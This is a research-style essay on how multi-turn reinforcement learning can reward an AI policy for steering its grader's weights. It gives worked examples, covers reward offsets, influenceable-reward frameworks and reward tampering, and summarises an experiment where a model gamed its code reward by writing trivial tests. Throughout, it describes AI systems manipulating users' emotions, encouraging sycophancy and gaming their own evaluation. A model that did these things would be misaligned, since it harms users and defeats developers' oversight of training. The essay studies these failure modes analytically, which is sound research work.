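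Krueger and colleagues found that selection between learners can also bring back the long-term incentive. They trained a population of myopic agents and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Developers apply similar selection when they do several myopic training runs and keep the one with the best whole-conversation score.

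REFUEL's training credits an early reply for its effect on the whole conversation. ArmoRM's gate is designed to set its 19 weights from everything before the final reply, so an early reply could earn credit by changing those weights. REFUEL's results are consistent with early replies either preparing for better later ones or steering the weights. At the first turn, REFUEL and the version that trained only the last reply on its own histories both won 55.2 per cent of comparisons. REFUEL led by 0.8 to 4.8 points at each later turn, although the sampling error on each figure is about two points. GPT-4 judged these comparisons but did not supply the training reward, so a trick that worked only on ArmoRM's gate would not have raised the win rates, though an early reply that influenced both graders could have.

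### Replies that share a history share their weights

Many algorithms learn from comparisons, and some comparisons remove the grader's dependence on the history. If the policy writes two replies, y and y′, to the same history h, their rewards differ by

R(h, y) − R(h, y′) = w(h)·[r(h, y) − r(h, y′)]

If the gate depends only on the history h, the grader scores both replies with the same weights, so neither can score higher than the other by getting more favourable ones. Anything the grader adds equally to every reply at h cancels when the two scores are compared.

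*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this kind of cancellation. Its derivation contains a term that depends only on the prompt and takes a lot of computation to estimate. The term drops out because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that the term remains when the training data contain single scored replies instead of pairs, so the method has to learn it explicitly.

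Now suppose that two conversations diverge at the first turn. At the second turn they have different histories, h and h′, and the difference between their rewards is

R(h, y) − R(h′, y′) = w(h)·r(h, y) − w(h′)·r(h′, y′)

The two sets of weights no longer match, so one conversation can beat the other because of its weights alone. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, had a related problem adapting preference training to multi-step tasks. The term that depended only on the prompt now differs at each step, so it does not cancel between two sequences that pass through different states. They changed the constraint on the policy to make the term constant, then adjusted for length. This lets the terms cancel, but it would not remove a difference in the grader's weights. Their loss also gives early steps more influence. In a three-step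 sequence with γ at 0.9, the steps are multiplied by 1, 0.63 and 0.30.

Multi-turn methods routinely compare conversations that diverged early. Qian and colleagues train on groups of conversations that share only the user's opening query. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* also compares a policy's continuation with a rival conversation that restarts from the first message. REFUEL assigns credit more precisely by copying a conversation up to some turn, having the policy write two different replies there, and letting it finish both versions. The difference between the two final scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in the replies' expected returns. If one reply shifts the gate, training credits that reply with the resulting gain or loss.

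### Why unequal scores are enough

Take a reply that scores a on accuracy and b on warmth. If accuracy has weight w, the reward is

R = wa + (1 − w)b

If earlier text raises w, the weight on accuracy, by δ and the reply stays the same, the reward changes by δ(a − b). A shift therefore increases the reward only if it moves weight toward the higher of the two scores. If the scores are equal, shifting the weight doesn't change the reward.

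With more components, the gain from a shift is the sum of each change in weight times the corresponding score. Because the weights sum to one, weight added to one component must come from others, so the gain can be no larger than the amount of weight moved times the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In Huang and colleagues' leaking-pipe example, 0.2 of the total in the parent's weights moved across a one-point gap in scores, which accounts for the whole 0.2 difference in the overall score.

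A policy gains when weight moves toward the component on which it scores higher, regardless of how it compares with other policies. If a judge is strict about facts and generous about tone, a typical assistant might score 0.4 on accuracy and 0.95 on warmth. A policy that scores 0.5 and 0.9 is more accurate than usual and less warm, but it still gains when weight moves toward warmth, because 0.9 exceeds 0.5. A difference in scale between the components is enough to create this incentive, and scales from different sources will seldom match exactly. Rescaling can reverse the incentive without removing it. Subtracting the typical scores would give this policy 0.10 on accuracy and −0.05 on warmth, so it would then gain when weight moves toward accuracy.

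The calculation assumes that the later reply gets the same component scores under either history. But an emotional turn may make it harder to give an accurate answer, or raise the judge's standard for warmth. A large enough drop in the component scores would cancel the gain from the shifted weights.

### A worked example

A policy can open a two-turn conversation in a plain or an emotional style. Its second reply scores 0.5 on accuracy and 0.9 on warmth either way. The plain opener earns 0.70 and leaves accuracy with a weight of 0.8 at turn 2. The emotional opener earns 0.60 and lowers that weight to 0.3. The comparison case uses frozen weights, which developers fix before the policy speaks and keep for the whole conversation.

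| Opener | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Emotional | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78 | 1.38 |
| Emotional, frozen weights | 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 | 1.18 |

The emotional opener is worse by the grader's own standard and does not improve the second reply, but it still gives the higher total. With a discount factor γ, which is usually 1, the totals are 0.70 + 0.58γ without steering and 0.60 + 0.78γ with it, so steering gives the higher total when γ exceeds 0.5.

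GRPO amplifies this small difference by comparing conversations within a group. If it samples two conversations with each opener, the total rewards are 1.28, 1.28, 1.38 and 1.38. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the emotional conversations an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. The signs would reverse if the weights were frozen or if training counted only the first turn's reward.

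The emotional opener lowers the reward at turn 1 by 0.10, and the second reply's two scores are 0.4 apart. At γ = 1, the opener makes up for this loss if it shifts a quarter of the total weight from the lower score to the higher one. If the shift lasted for four later turns with the same scores, shifting about 0.06 of the total weight would be enough.

The incentive to steer would fade if the policy became more accurate and closed the gap between its scores, but steering weakens the training pressure to become more accurate. Raising accuracy by 0.1 at turn 2 adds 0.08 to the reward after a plain opener but only 0.03 after an emotional one, so the more often the policy steers by opening with emotion, the less training pushes it to improve its accuracy.

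### Reward offsets

A grader can also favour emotional conversations without changing any weights, through a reward offset like the five points for tearful conversations. If the offset is c(h), the reward becomes

R(h, y) = c(h) + w(h)·r(h, y)

Preference pairs that share a history cannot determine c(h). *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley-Terry score that fits the choices exactly is unique only up to an additive constant. If every comparison stays within a single history, each history has its own free constant. The reward model still outputs a number, so c(h) depends on the model's architecture, its starting parameters and how it generalises from other conversations.

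Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the theory does not require both replies to answer the same prompt. Comparisons between histories would fix the free constants relative to one another, but they would not necessarily remove the offset, because raters who find emotional conversations more moving would build it into the data.

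Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how developers use the reward model. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. Single-turn training that compares replies to one history can tolerate any offset c(h), because the offset cancels. But a multi-turn return includes c(h₁) + c(h₂) + …, and the policy's replies help determine every history after the first.

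Some offsets remain harmless over many turns. Skalse and colleagues build on potential shaping, a 1999 result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which policies are best. Φ can be any function of the state that equals zero at the end. With γ = 1, the additions over a conversation sum to −Φ(h₁), and the policy cannot affect h₁. A grader's offset would be harmless in this way if it added five points when a conversation turned tearful and subtracted them when the tears stopped or the conversation ended.

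A grader that adds five points for every tearful turn can reward a policy for making the user tearful. In a ten-turn conversation, a first reply that made a calm user tearful for the other nine turns would earn the policy 45 extra points. If the user arrived in tears and stayed that way whatever the policy wrote, the added points would have no effect on training.

An offset and a weight shift can produce identical returns. In the worked example, the emotional opener would still total 1.38 if the accuracy weight stayed at 0.8 after both openers and the grader added 0.20 to every reply in the emotional conversation. But the offset would benefit any policy, while the weight shift benefits only a policy that scores higher on warmth than on accuracy. If the two scores were reversed, the weight shift would lower the second reply's reward from 0.82 to 0.62. The offset also leaves the weights for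 the second reply unchanged, so improving that reply's accuracy raises its reward by as much as before.

Whether training rewards steering depends on where each component's scale starts. Suppose we add 0.4 to every accuracy score, so that the second reply in the worked example scores 0.9 on both components. Replies to the same history all gain equally, so their ranking doesn't change. But the second reply now earns 0.90 under either set of weights, so the plain opener wins by the 0.10 it gained at turn 1. Preference pairs that compare replies to the same history therefore cannot show whether training rewards steering. ArmoRM learns the level of each score from the absolute grades in its training data, so graders who were generous about one quality could create an incentive to steer.

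### Whether training would find the shift

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise reward, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. In the worked example the incentive is present, and credit for the whole conversation can reveal it. The policy may still never pursue it, because it rarely writes the right opener or other ways to raise the reward matter more.

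Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training data cover, if its estimates are accurate enough. They add that policy-gradient methods cannot explore strategically and so should not be expected to find the best policy overall. Training would probably not discover a weight shift that required a bizarre string of words. But most policies already produce sympathy, reassurance and remarks about how hard something must be.

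Under the idealised form of REFUEL's update, a rare opener could become common within a few rounds. Each round multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(η × the difference in their expected returns), where η sets the step size. With a difference of 0.10 and an invented η of 10, the odds grow 2.7-fold per round, so an opener used 1 per cent of the time would reach 60 per cent after five rounds. A penalty that ties the policy to its original version would slow or stop this growth, but REFUEL measures each step from the previous round's policy, so the changes can accumulate.

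Real scores are noisy. If the totals of individual conversations had a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.10 would be too small to detect by comparing one emotional conversation with one plain one. Comparing about 36 emotional conversations with a much larger number of plain ones would make the difference twice its standard error. If 1 per cent of conversations are emotional, that requires roughly 3,600 conversations in total. Qian and colleagues' environments contain 3,426 training tasks, and each task yields several conversations per pass, so even a small research project collects that many.

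Developers may also make the model try more varied replies on purpose. Jiang and colleagues warn that a policy with little variety gives unreliable estimates for replies it seldom writes. They suggest, as one remedy, prompting the model to pick characteristics such as tone, emoji use and length at random. This would help training find better ways of talking to users, but it would also produce many of the openings most likely to shift a gate between accuracy and warmth.

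Capability may also matter. Krueger and colleagues measured how much a simulated news recommender changed its own audience. Selection between learners increased that change only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent, and reduced it among weaker ones. If language models behave similarly, experiments with small models could miss an effect that appears in larger ones.

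## Steering, legitimate adaptation and tampering

An assistant whose replies change the weights on its later replies may simply be doing its job. A well-chosen question can uncover the user's real problem, and a good grader should then weigh the next answer differently. Steering is a narrower behaviour that passes three tests:

1. Cause: the policy's earlier reply moved the later weights away from where an ordinary reply would have left them.
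2. Gain: the later replies earned more under the shifted weights than the same replies would have earned without the shift.
3. Reinforcement: training made the earlier reply more common because of that gain.

The gain from shifting the weights is (w′ − w)·r′, where w are the weights an ordinary earlier reply would have led to, w′ are the weights the policy's earlier reply led to, and r′ are the component scores of the policy's later reply.

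A clarifying question can change both the model's next answer and the weights used to score it. Suppose that after an ordinary reply, accuracy and warmth would each have a weight of 0.5, and the next answer would score 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth, for a reward of 0.70. After the question, the weights are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, and a better-informed answer scores 0.9 and 0.8, for a reward of 0.88. That answer would have earned 0.85 under the equal weights, so 0.15 of the increase comes from the better answer and only 0.03 from the shift in weights. Training would have made the question more common even without the 0.03, so this is steering only to a very slight degree.

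The result depends on which answer we re-score. The new weights would have cut the old answer's reward by 0.12, because that answer scored higher on warmth than on accuracy. But the old answer doesn't occur in the new conversation, so training never scores it there.

A reply can pass the third test only if it is credited for later turns as well as with its own immediate reward, as in one of the schemes that Qian and colleagues tried.

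Accidental drift, such as openings that grow warmer only because later replies did, also fails the reinforcement test. The warmer openings may move the weights and raise the reward, but that increase in reward did not make them more common, so removing it from their credit would not make them rarer. Drift may still leave the user no better off than steering would, because it can distort the weights as badly.

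The tests also do not show whether the new weights suit the conversation. A behaviour can pass all three and still produce weights that a careful developer would want.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a user complains of sleeping badly. The assistant asks a careful question, the user discloses thoughts of suicide, and the gate raises the weight on safety from 0.2 to 0.7, as it should. If the assistant's next reply scores 0.95 for safety and 0.60 for helpfulness, the shift adds 0.175 to the reward, and training may reinforce the question partly because of that increase.

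What the policy learns depends on which words make the gate change the reward weights. If only a user's disclosure does this, asking about suicide raises the reward only with users who have something to disclose, and the policy learns to find people in danger. If the word "suicide" in the assistant's own question is enough, asking raises the reward with every user, including someone who wants help with a parking fine. Both policies pass the three tests, but the second changes only the transcript, without uncovering any fact about the user.

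*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose incentives fit the benign version. The agent treats the user's true goal as a fixed unknown and everything the user provides as evidence about it. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. The paper warns that even this can go wrong, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user.

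In the second case, an assistant writes that brevity matters most here, and the judge model gives more weight to brevity from then on, even though nothing about the user has changed. This is a clear case of steering if the policy writes good short answers and poor long ones, and training reinforced the announcement because it brought extra reward. The same announcement can be legitimate if the user had already asked for short answers. The judge would probably have favoured brevity anyway, so the announcement would fail the test for cause.

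Changing a user's preferences with a good argument is harder to classify as legitimate adaptation or tampering. Suppose a user wants the fastest possible marathon plan, the assistant explains the risk of injury, and the user now prefers a gentler plan. The gate then gives more weight to caution, which the policy happens to be good at. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already wanted from people whose values change. This runner may always have wanted to finish uninjured, in which case the assistant only gave them a relevant fact. If the assistant had instead persuaded the runner to care more about companionship than speed, we couldn't use the runner's earlier preferences to decide whether that was an improvement.

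*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about AI systems that learn from people's shifting moral judgements, argues that developers need to know the mechanism behind a change before deciding whether to follow it. The same applies here, since a sound argument and a flattering falsehood can produce identical weights. The three tests can't distinguish the two either, but they can show why the policy argues as it does. For example, if it recommends caution when it scores well on caution and speed when it scores well on speed, its recommendations are following its own scores.

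In the last case, the assistant invites an opinion and then agrees with it. This often raises the reward even if the weights stay the same, because the user's opinion gives the assistant something to agree with. Suppose rapport has a weight of 0.3 and accuracy a weight of 0.7, and the next reply scores 0.5 for accuracy. Agreeing with the user raises the reply's rapport score from 0.6 to 0.9 and its reward from 0.53 to 0.62. This gain comes from sycophancy that the assistant set up a turn earlier. If the exchange also moves both weights to 0.5, the reward rises to 0.70, and only this last 0.08 can count as a gain from steering. Someone who measured only the total would have trouble telling the two effects apart.

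### When actions change the reward function

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models the underlying problem. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order some. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one, and its own behaviour in between may have affected what she now wants.

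The usual model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. An agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function gives the agent a number. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states, s
- a set of actions, a
- a set of reward parameters, θ
- a reward function R_θ for each θ, which scores an action and its result
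- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next set of parameters

The transition rule makes influence possible because, under it, an action can change both the state of the world and the standard for scoring later actions.

For a grader with a gate, the conversation history corresponds to the state of a DR-MDP, the policy's reply to the action, and the reward weights to θ. The timing also matches, because an action taken under θₜ in a DR-MDP can change θₜ₊₁, and a reply can change the weights only on later turns.

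The main difference is that θ originally stands for a human mind, including whatever affects how a person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. When a person's mind changes, the new view deserves some respect, even if the change came about badly. But a gate's weights matter only as far as they reflect what the user needs or the developers intended. If the announcement about brevity shifts them, the developers can call the new weights wrong. If a good argument shifts them, a person's mind has changed too, and the original problem returns. It also returns when the grader is a human user, or a simulated user like the one Naous and colleagues built, which both reacts to the assistant and rates it.

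A gate is also easier to examine than a mind. Anyone with access to the gate can compute its weights for any conversation history and re-score a reply under different weights, but we can't check how Alice would have judged the reply if she had never met the assistant.

Carroll and colleagues argue for keeping θ separate from the state, because merging the two doesn't settle which parameters should score each action. We can merge them and write a single reward function, as the formula R(h, y) for a gated grader does, since the history determines the weights. But if we then maximise the sum of the rewards in the obvious way, we have chosen to score each action by whatever parameters hold at that moment. Keeping θ separate shows that this is one choice among others.

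### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's two states of mind rate the system's actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

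Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of parameters that can arise. Bob's DR-MDP is ambiguous because no policy can satisfy both versions of him.

Carroll and colleagues' "real-time reward" scores each action by Bob's view at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30, so the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A grader that applies its current weights at every turn uses the same rule, which is why the emotional opener led to a higher total reward in the two-turn example.

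To say that a system influenced someone, we need a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inactive policy, which does nothing at every step. The reward parameters can still change over time under this policy, possibly at random. Another policy influences the reward if it makes some sequences of parameter values more or less likely than they are under the inactive policy. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the reward.

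This definition is broader than steering because it includes side effects. If a policy had to behave randomly to score well, and its random behaviour happened to upset people, this would count as an incentive for influence even though upsetting them did not raise the score. Steering requires that the shift itself increased the reward and that training responded to that increase.

The comparison is also harder to make in a conversation, where even silence has an effect. A cold reply to a distressed user might shift the weights more than a kind one. The test for cause therefore uses an ordinary reply as its baseline. The reply the model would have given before reinforcement learning is one reasonable choice, but a different baseline could change the result.

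### When influence must pay

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues' paper gives a general condition under which influence becomes optimal. It covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and two sets of parameters. The agent can reach a state where a certain action switches the parameters from the first set to the second, and nothing can switch them back.

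Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change, judged by the new parameters, than any policy can earn by avoiding the change, judged by the old ones. Then, by the theorem, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the change if the horizon is long enough. The proof relies on the fact that any reward lost in reaching the change is lost only once. Averaged over more steps, that loss becomes negligible, while the advantage per step remains.

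Bob's case has the same trade-off, although the theorem doesn't cover it because doing nothing restores his original view. The first exposure earns 110 less than doing nothing, but each later one earns 90 more, so it takes two later exposures to recover the loss.

Conversations fit the theorem's conditions poorly because they are often short, users are unpredictable, and weights can move back. In the emotional-support system that Huang and colleagues built, the weight on validating feelings declines during a conversation. A policy may therefore have to keep giving up reward to hold the weights at values that favor it, or run out of turns before it recovers the reward it gave up. The theorem suggests that a lasting shift is more worthwhile in longer conversations, but it doesn't predict how often steering will occur.

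### Which parameters should count

Real-time reward is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Two others also score every step by parameters that actually occur, but use only the first set or only the last. Over three steps, Bob's case comes out like this:

| Parameters that score every step | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
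| Those in force at the time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Show |
| The initial ones | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| The final ones | +300 | 30 | Show |

Scoring with the final parameters gives the strongest incentive for influence, because a converted Bob approves of his own conversion in retrospect. Influence earns more reward even over a single step, 100 against 10. A judge that rates a whole conversation after reading it works in much the same way. A reply can affect the weights such a judge applies to it, which is impossible with a gate that reads only the history. An opening that makes the judge give warmth more weight is therefore rated higher for its own warmth, as are later warm replies.

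Carroll and colleagues show another weakness of current parameters with a smaller example. Under a person's original view, doing nothing earns 5 and influence earns 0. Under the influenced view, doing nothing earns 25 and influence earns 20. Doing nothing earns more under both views, yet over three steps, a system that influences the person twice and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for doing nothing throughout. The influenced view adds 20 to both rewards, so it is a reward offset like the five points for tearful conversations.

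Using the initial parameters avoids all this in Bob's case, at least if he starts out in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under those parameters is to keep him one, and to change his mind back if it later changes by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie values at the outset and is then trained to maximise that over long conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a person kept in one state of mind may go on endorsing it.

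Frozen weights have the same weakness. If a user opens with a brisk question about medicine doses and the grader fixes a high weight on brevity, that weight still applies three turns later when the user mentions an overdose. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the broader philosophical argument that any fixed statement of values will poorly suit situations the AI system itself brings about, because nobody could have foreseen what would matter in them. That seems too strong for a short chat about a tax form, but the overdose example shows that fixed weights can become unsuitable within a few turns.

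Scoring by the initial parameters doesn't rule out influence either. Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant scored by his initial ambition does best by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would then rate every further step at −10. Similarly, freezing the weights removes the gain from shifting them, but a policy can still gain from changing the user if that makes good component scores easier to get.

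### The remaining objectives

The other five objectives try to limit influence more directly, and each has its own fault:

| Objective | How it works | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores by the parameters that would have arisen without the system | Ignores improvements the system could help people make, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Scores by current parameters, but allows only policies that leave their natural course unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
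| Myopic | Counts only the immediate reward | Makes the system less capable, and can still favour influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Scores everything by one chosen set of parameters | Somebody has to choose the right set, and the system may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Requires every set of parameters to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, then rules out policies that could be improved for one set at no cost to another | Often allows only inaction |

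ParetoUD works well when the views have enough in common. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either one. Bob's two views have no such point of agreement, so the system has to leave him alone.

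Carroll and colleagues illustrate a deeper difficulty with a second example that uses Bob's numbers. Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but once energised she rates it at +100 and wishes the trainer would nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories but might approve of nudging Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no objective that uses only the numbers can treat them differently.

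These are toy examples with invented rewards, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Someone could also deny that Bob and Diana deserve different treatment. But if the two cases do differ in this way, better mathematics can't replace a judgement about which changes are legitimate. The same is true for a grader, because the weights and scores could be identical in the suicide and brevity cases. A developer therefore has to look at what caused the shift.

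### Weights that are meant to move

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an emotional-support system whose reward weights can change, though it doesn't reward a reply directly for changing them. The simulated user has an emotional state and a cognitive state, which covers how the user understands their situation. The weight on cognitive guidance is highest when the user is moderately aroused and falls when the user is very agitated or very flat. The rest of the weight goes to emotional soothing. The assistant's replies can calm or agitate the user and so change the weights, as the designers intend.

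To score a reply, the system simulates the conversation a few turns ahead and measures how much each of the two states improves. It then combines the two improvements using the weights from before the reply, which are the same for every candidate. A reply that calms the user gets credit for the calming, valued by the user's needs at the time, but no extra credit for changing the weights on later turns. It would get that extra credit if the system scored whole conversations with a live gate. The system updates the weights before each reply, so unlike frozen weights, they reflect the user's current needs.

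Moving weights did better than constant equal ones in Bo and colleagues' own simulator. The emotional and cognitive scores averaged 79.09 with moving weights and 74.51 with equal ones. Huang and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction, but neither result shows that real users benefited.

Two routes to influence remain. The first is that the simulated user improves more when a reply matches their current needs, so a reply can still score higher by moving the user, within the few simulated turns, toward needs that the policy serves well. The second is an exception in the scoring rule. When one state improves and the other worsens, the system drops the weights and counts both equally, so that improvement in one doesn't hide harm to the other.

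That exception is meant to prevent harm, but it can backfire by creating a new way to shift the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that soothing has a weight of 0.9 and guidance 0.1. A reply that improves the emotional state by 1 and the cognitive state by 10 earns 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. A reply that worsens the emotional state by 1 and improves the cognitive state by 10 triggers equal weights and earns −0.5 + 5.0 = 4.5. The more harmful reply earns more because it changed its own weights. Bo and colleagues do not report that their policy exploited this.

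### Whether steering is tampering

Reward tampering means raising reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the task better. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an agent can do this by rewriting its reward function, influencing the people whose feedback trains that function, or manipulating the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues group the first two together because both change the reward function, and they treat manipulating the inputs as a separate kind.

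Their main illustration of a changed reward function is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal)

Each weight is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the weights start with the wrong signs. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects them. The agent can also flip each weight by stepping on a particular square. An agent that maximises total reward sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues classify this as tampering, and the agent has changed only its reward weights.

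The example also shows how lock-in can arise in an agent that judges the future by its present weights. If the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present weights will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

Whether steering belongs in the same category depends partly on what we count as part of the reward function. If the function is only the weighted sum, a policy that shifts the weights has changed the function, as in the grid world. If the function also includes the gate, the policy has changed only the function's input, because the gate would still give the same weights for the same history.

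A policy can change the reward function's input without manipulating it. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing how the reward function's observations relate to the facts that matter, beyond the range the designers intended. In one version of the grid world, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The assistant's announcement about brevity comes close to this if the gate is supposed to infer what the user wants, because it makes the transcript misleading about what the user wants. An opening that really upsets the user is different, because the policy has changed the user's actual mood and the transcript describes that mood accurately.

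Feedback tampering can occur when developers train the next grader on the conversations. If a policy draws out emotional exchanges and people rate them highly for warmth, the next grader's gate could learn to give warmth more weight. This effect would carry over into later conversations, whereas ordinary steering ends with the current one.

There is a good case that steering is not tampering. The developers built the grader to read the conversation and adjust its weights, and it did. The policy produced only text, as intended, used no hidden access and broke no rule. Everitt and colleagues exclude from tampering what they call gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly designed reward function without interfering with the reward process, and much steering looks like gaming. A looser definition would also make every useful clarifying question suspected tampering.

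Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering in terms of the designers' assumptions. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, and expect the reward to match their intentions if they do. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by making some of those conditions fail, which can happen even if the code stays intact. For example, Everitt and colleagues consider the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotions to get more likes. If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as tampering by present-day systems, though no algorithm has rewritten its reward function. Steering the reward's weights through a user's mood is very similar.

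The stronger position is that steering counts as tampering when the developers meant the weights to follow the user's needs and the policy has shifted them toward its own strengths. If the developers accepted the assistant's influence on the weights as part of the task, as Bo and colleagues did, that influence alone is not tampering. But developers seldom write down what they intended or accepted. The design of Huang and colleagues' rubric generator, for example, includes nothing to distinguish a shift warranted by the user's situation from one caused by the assistant's wording.

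One version of the condition requires the weights at each turn to match those that a trusted reference assistant would have led to with the same user. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar standard, which scores an agent by the reward function that a fixed, safe policy would have produced. The choice of reference matters a great deal. If the reference assistant never asked the sleepless user a careful question, it would never have learned of the suicidal thoughts, and the higher weight on safety would look like tampering.

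## Experiments in which models shape how they are graded

When a model writes both a program and the tests used to score it, the tests determine what the program has to do. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a model on both tasks, and it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. This is the closest controlled analogue of reward-weight steering, although the model did not talk to a user and writing the tests was part of its assigned task.

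### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues used 649 short programming problems for training and kept another 500 for evaluation. On each problem, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first reads the problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that correct code should return. It then reads the problem again with its own tests and writes the code. Each problem also comes with ten to twenty good tests that are not used in training. These supply the true reward because they show whether the code works.

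The training reward looks like this:

| Step | Main reward | Smaller adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write tests | A quality rating from 0 to 1, averaged over the tests | Up to 1 for supplying ten tests; −0.1 for a badly formatted answer |
| 2. Write code | The fraction of the model's own tests that the code passes | −0.002 per character; −1 if the code crashes the test environment |

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates the tests. A test scores 1 if its input is valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The rating leaves out whether the tests cover the whole problem, to imitate an overseer who can check only part of the work. First-step rewards count a tenth as much as second-step rewards.

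Farquhar and colleagues trained some models with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Under MONA each step earns credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. Here the test rating serves as that opinion. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in the credit they gave the tests. Leaving out any discount, it was:

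Ordinary credit for the tests = 0.1 × test score + code score

MONA credit for the tests = 0.1 × test score

After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had made the models better at programming, but the models' tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for code that capitalises the first and last letter of each word. The ordinary model tested this only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences and single letters. By about step 500, the ordinary model was typically writing one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten of its tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged, while the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Later the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and writing code that always returned a constant.

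Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher training reward than MONA but did badly on the held-out tests, where MONA did much better. Models in both groups tried the trick during training, but only those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning came to use it regularly.

The main part of the code's score fits the formula for a gated grader, though Farquhar and colleagues don't describe the tests as reward weights. We can treat each possible input as a reward component that scores 1 if the code handles the input correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The weight on an input is then its share of the ten tests. Suppose the code returns every list unchanged, and two of ten varied tests use lists that are already sorted. The code passes those two and scores 0.2. If all ten tests instead use the same sorted list, that input gets all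 the weight and the same code scores 1.0.

The model gains much less from the trick if it can already sort. Leaving out the sorting function saves eight characters, which adds 0.016 to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues think the length penalty helps explain why the behaviour was so strong on this problem. The trick also did not reduce the reward at the first step, because ten copies of a correct test earned full marks.

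Credit from the second step probably explains most of the difference, because the MONA model earned the same first-step rewards and kept writing varied tests. Simple tests may also have been easier to get right, which could have made them more common even without later rewards.

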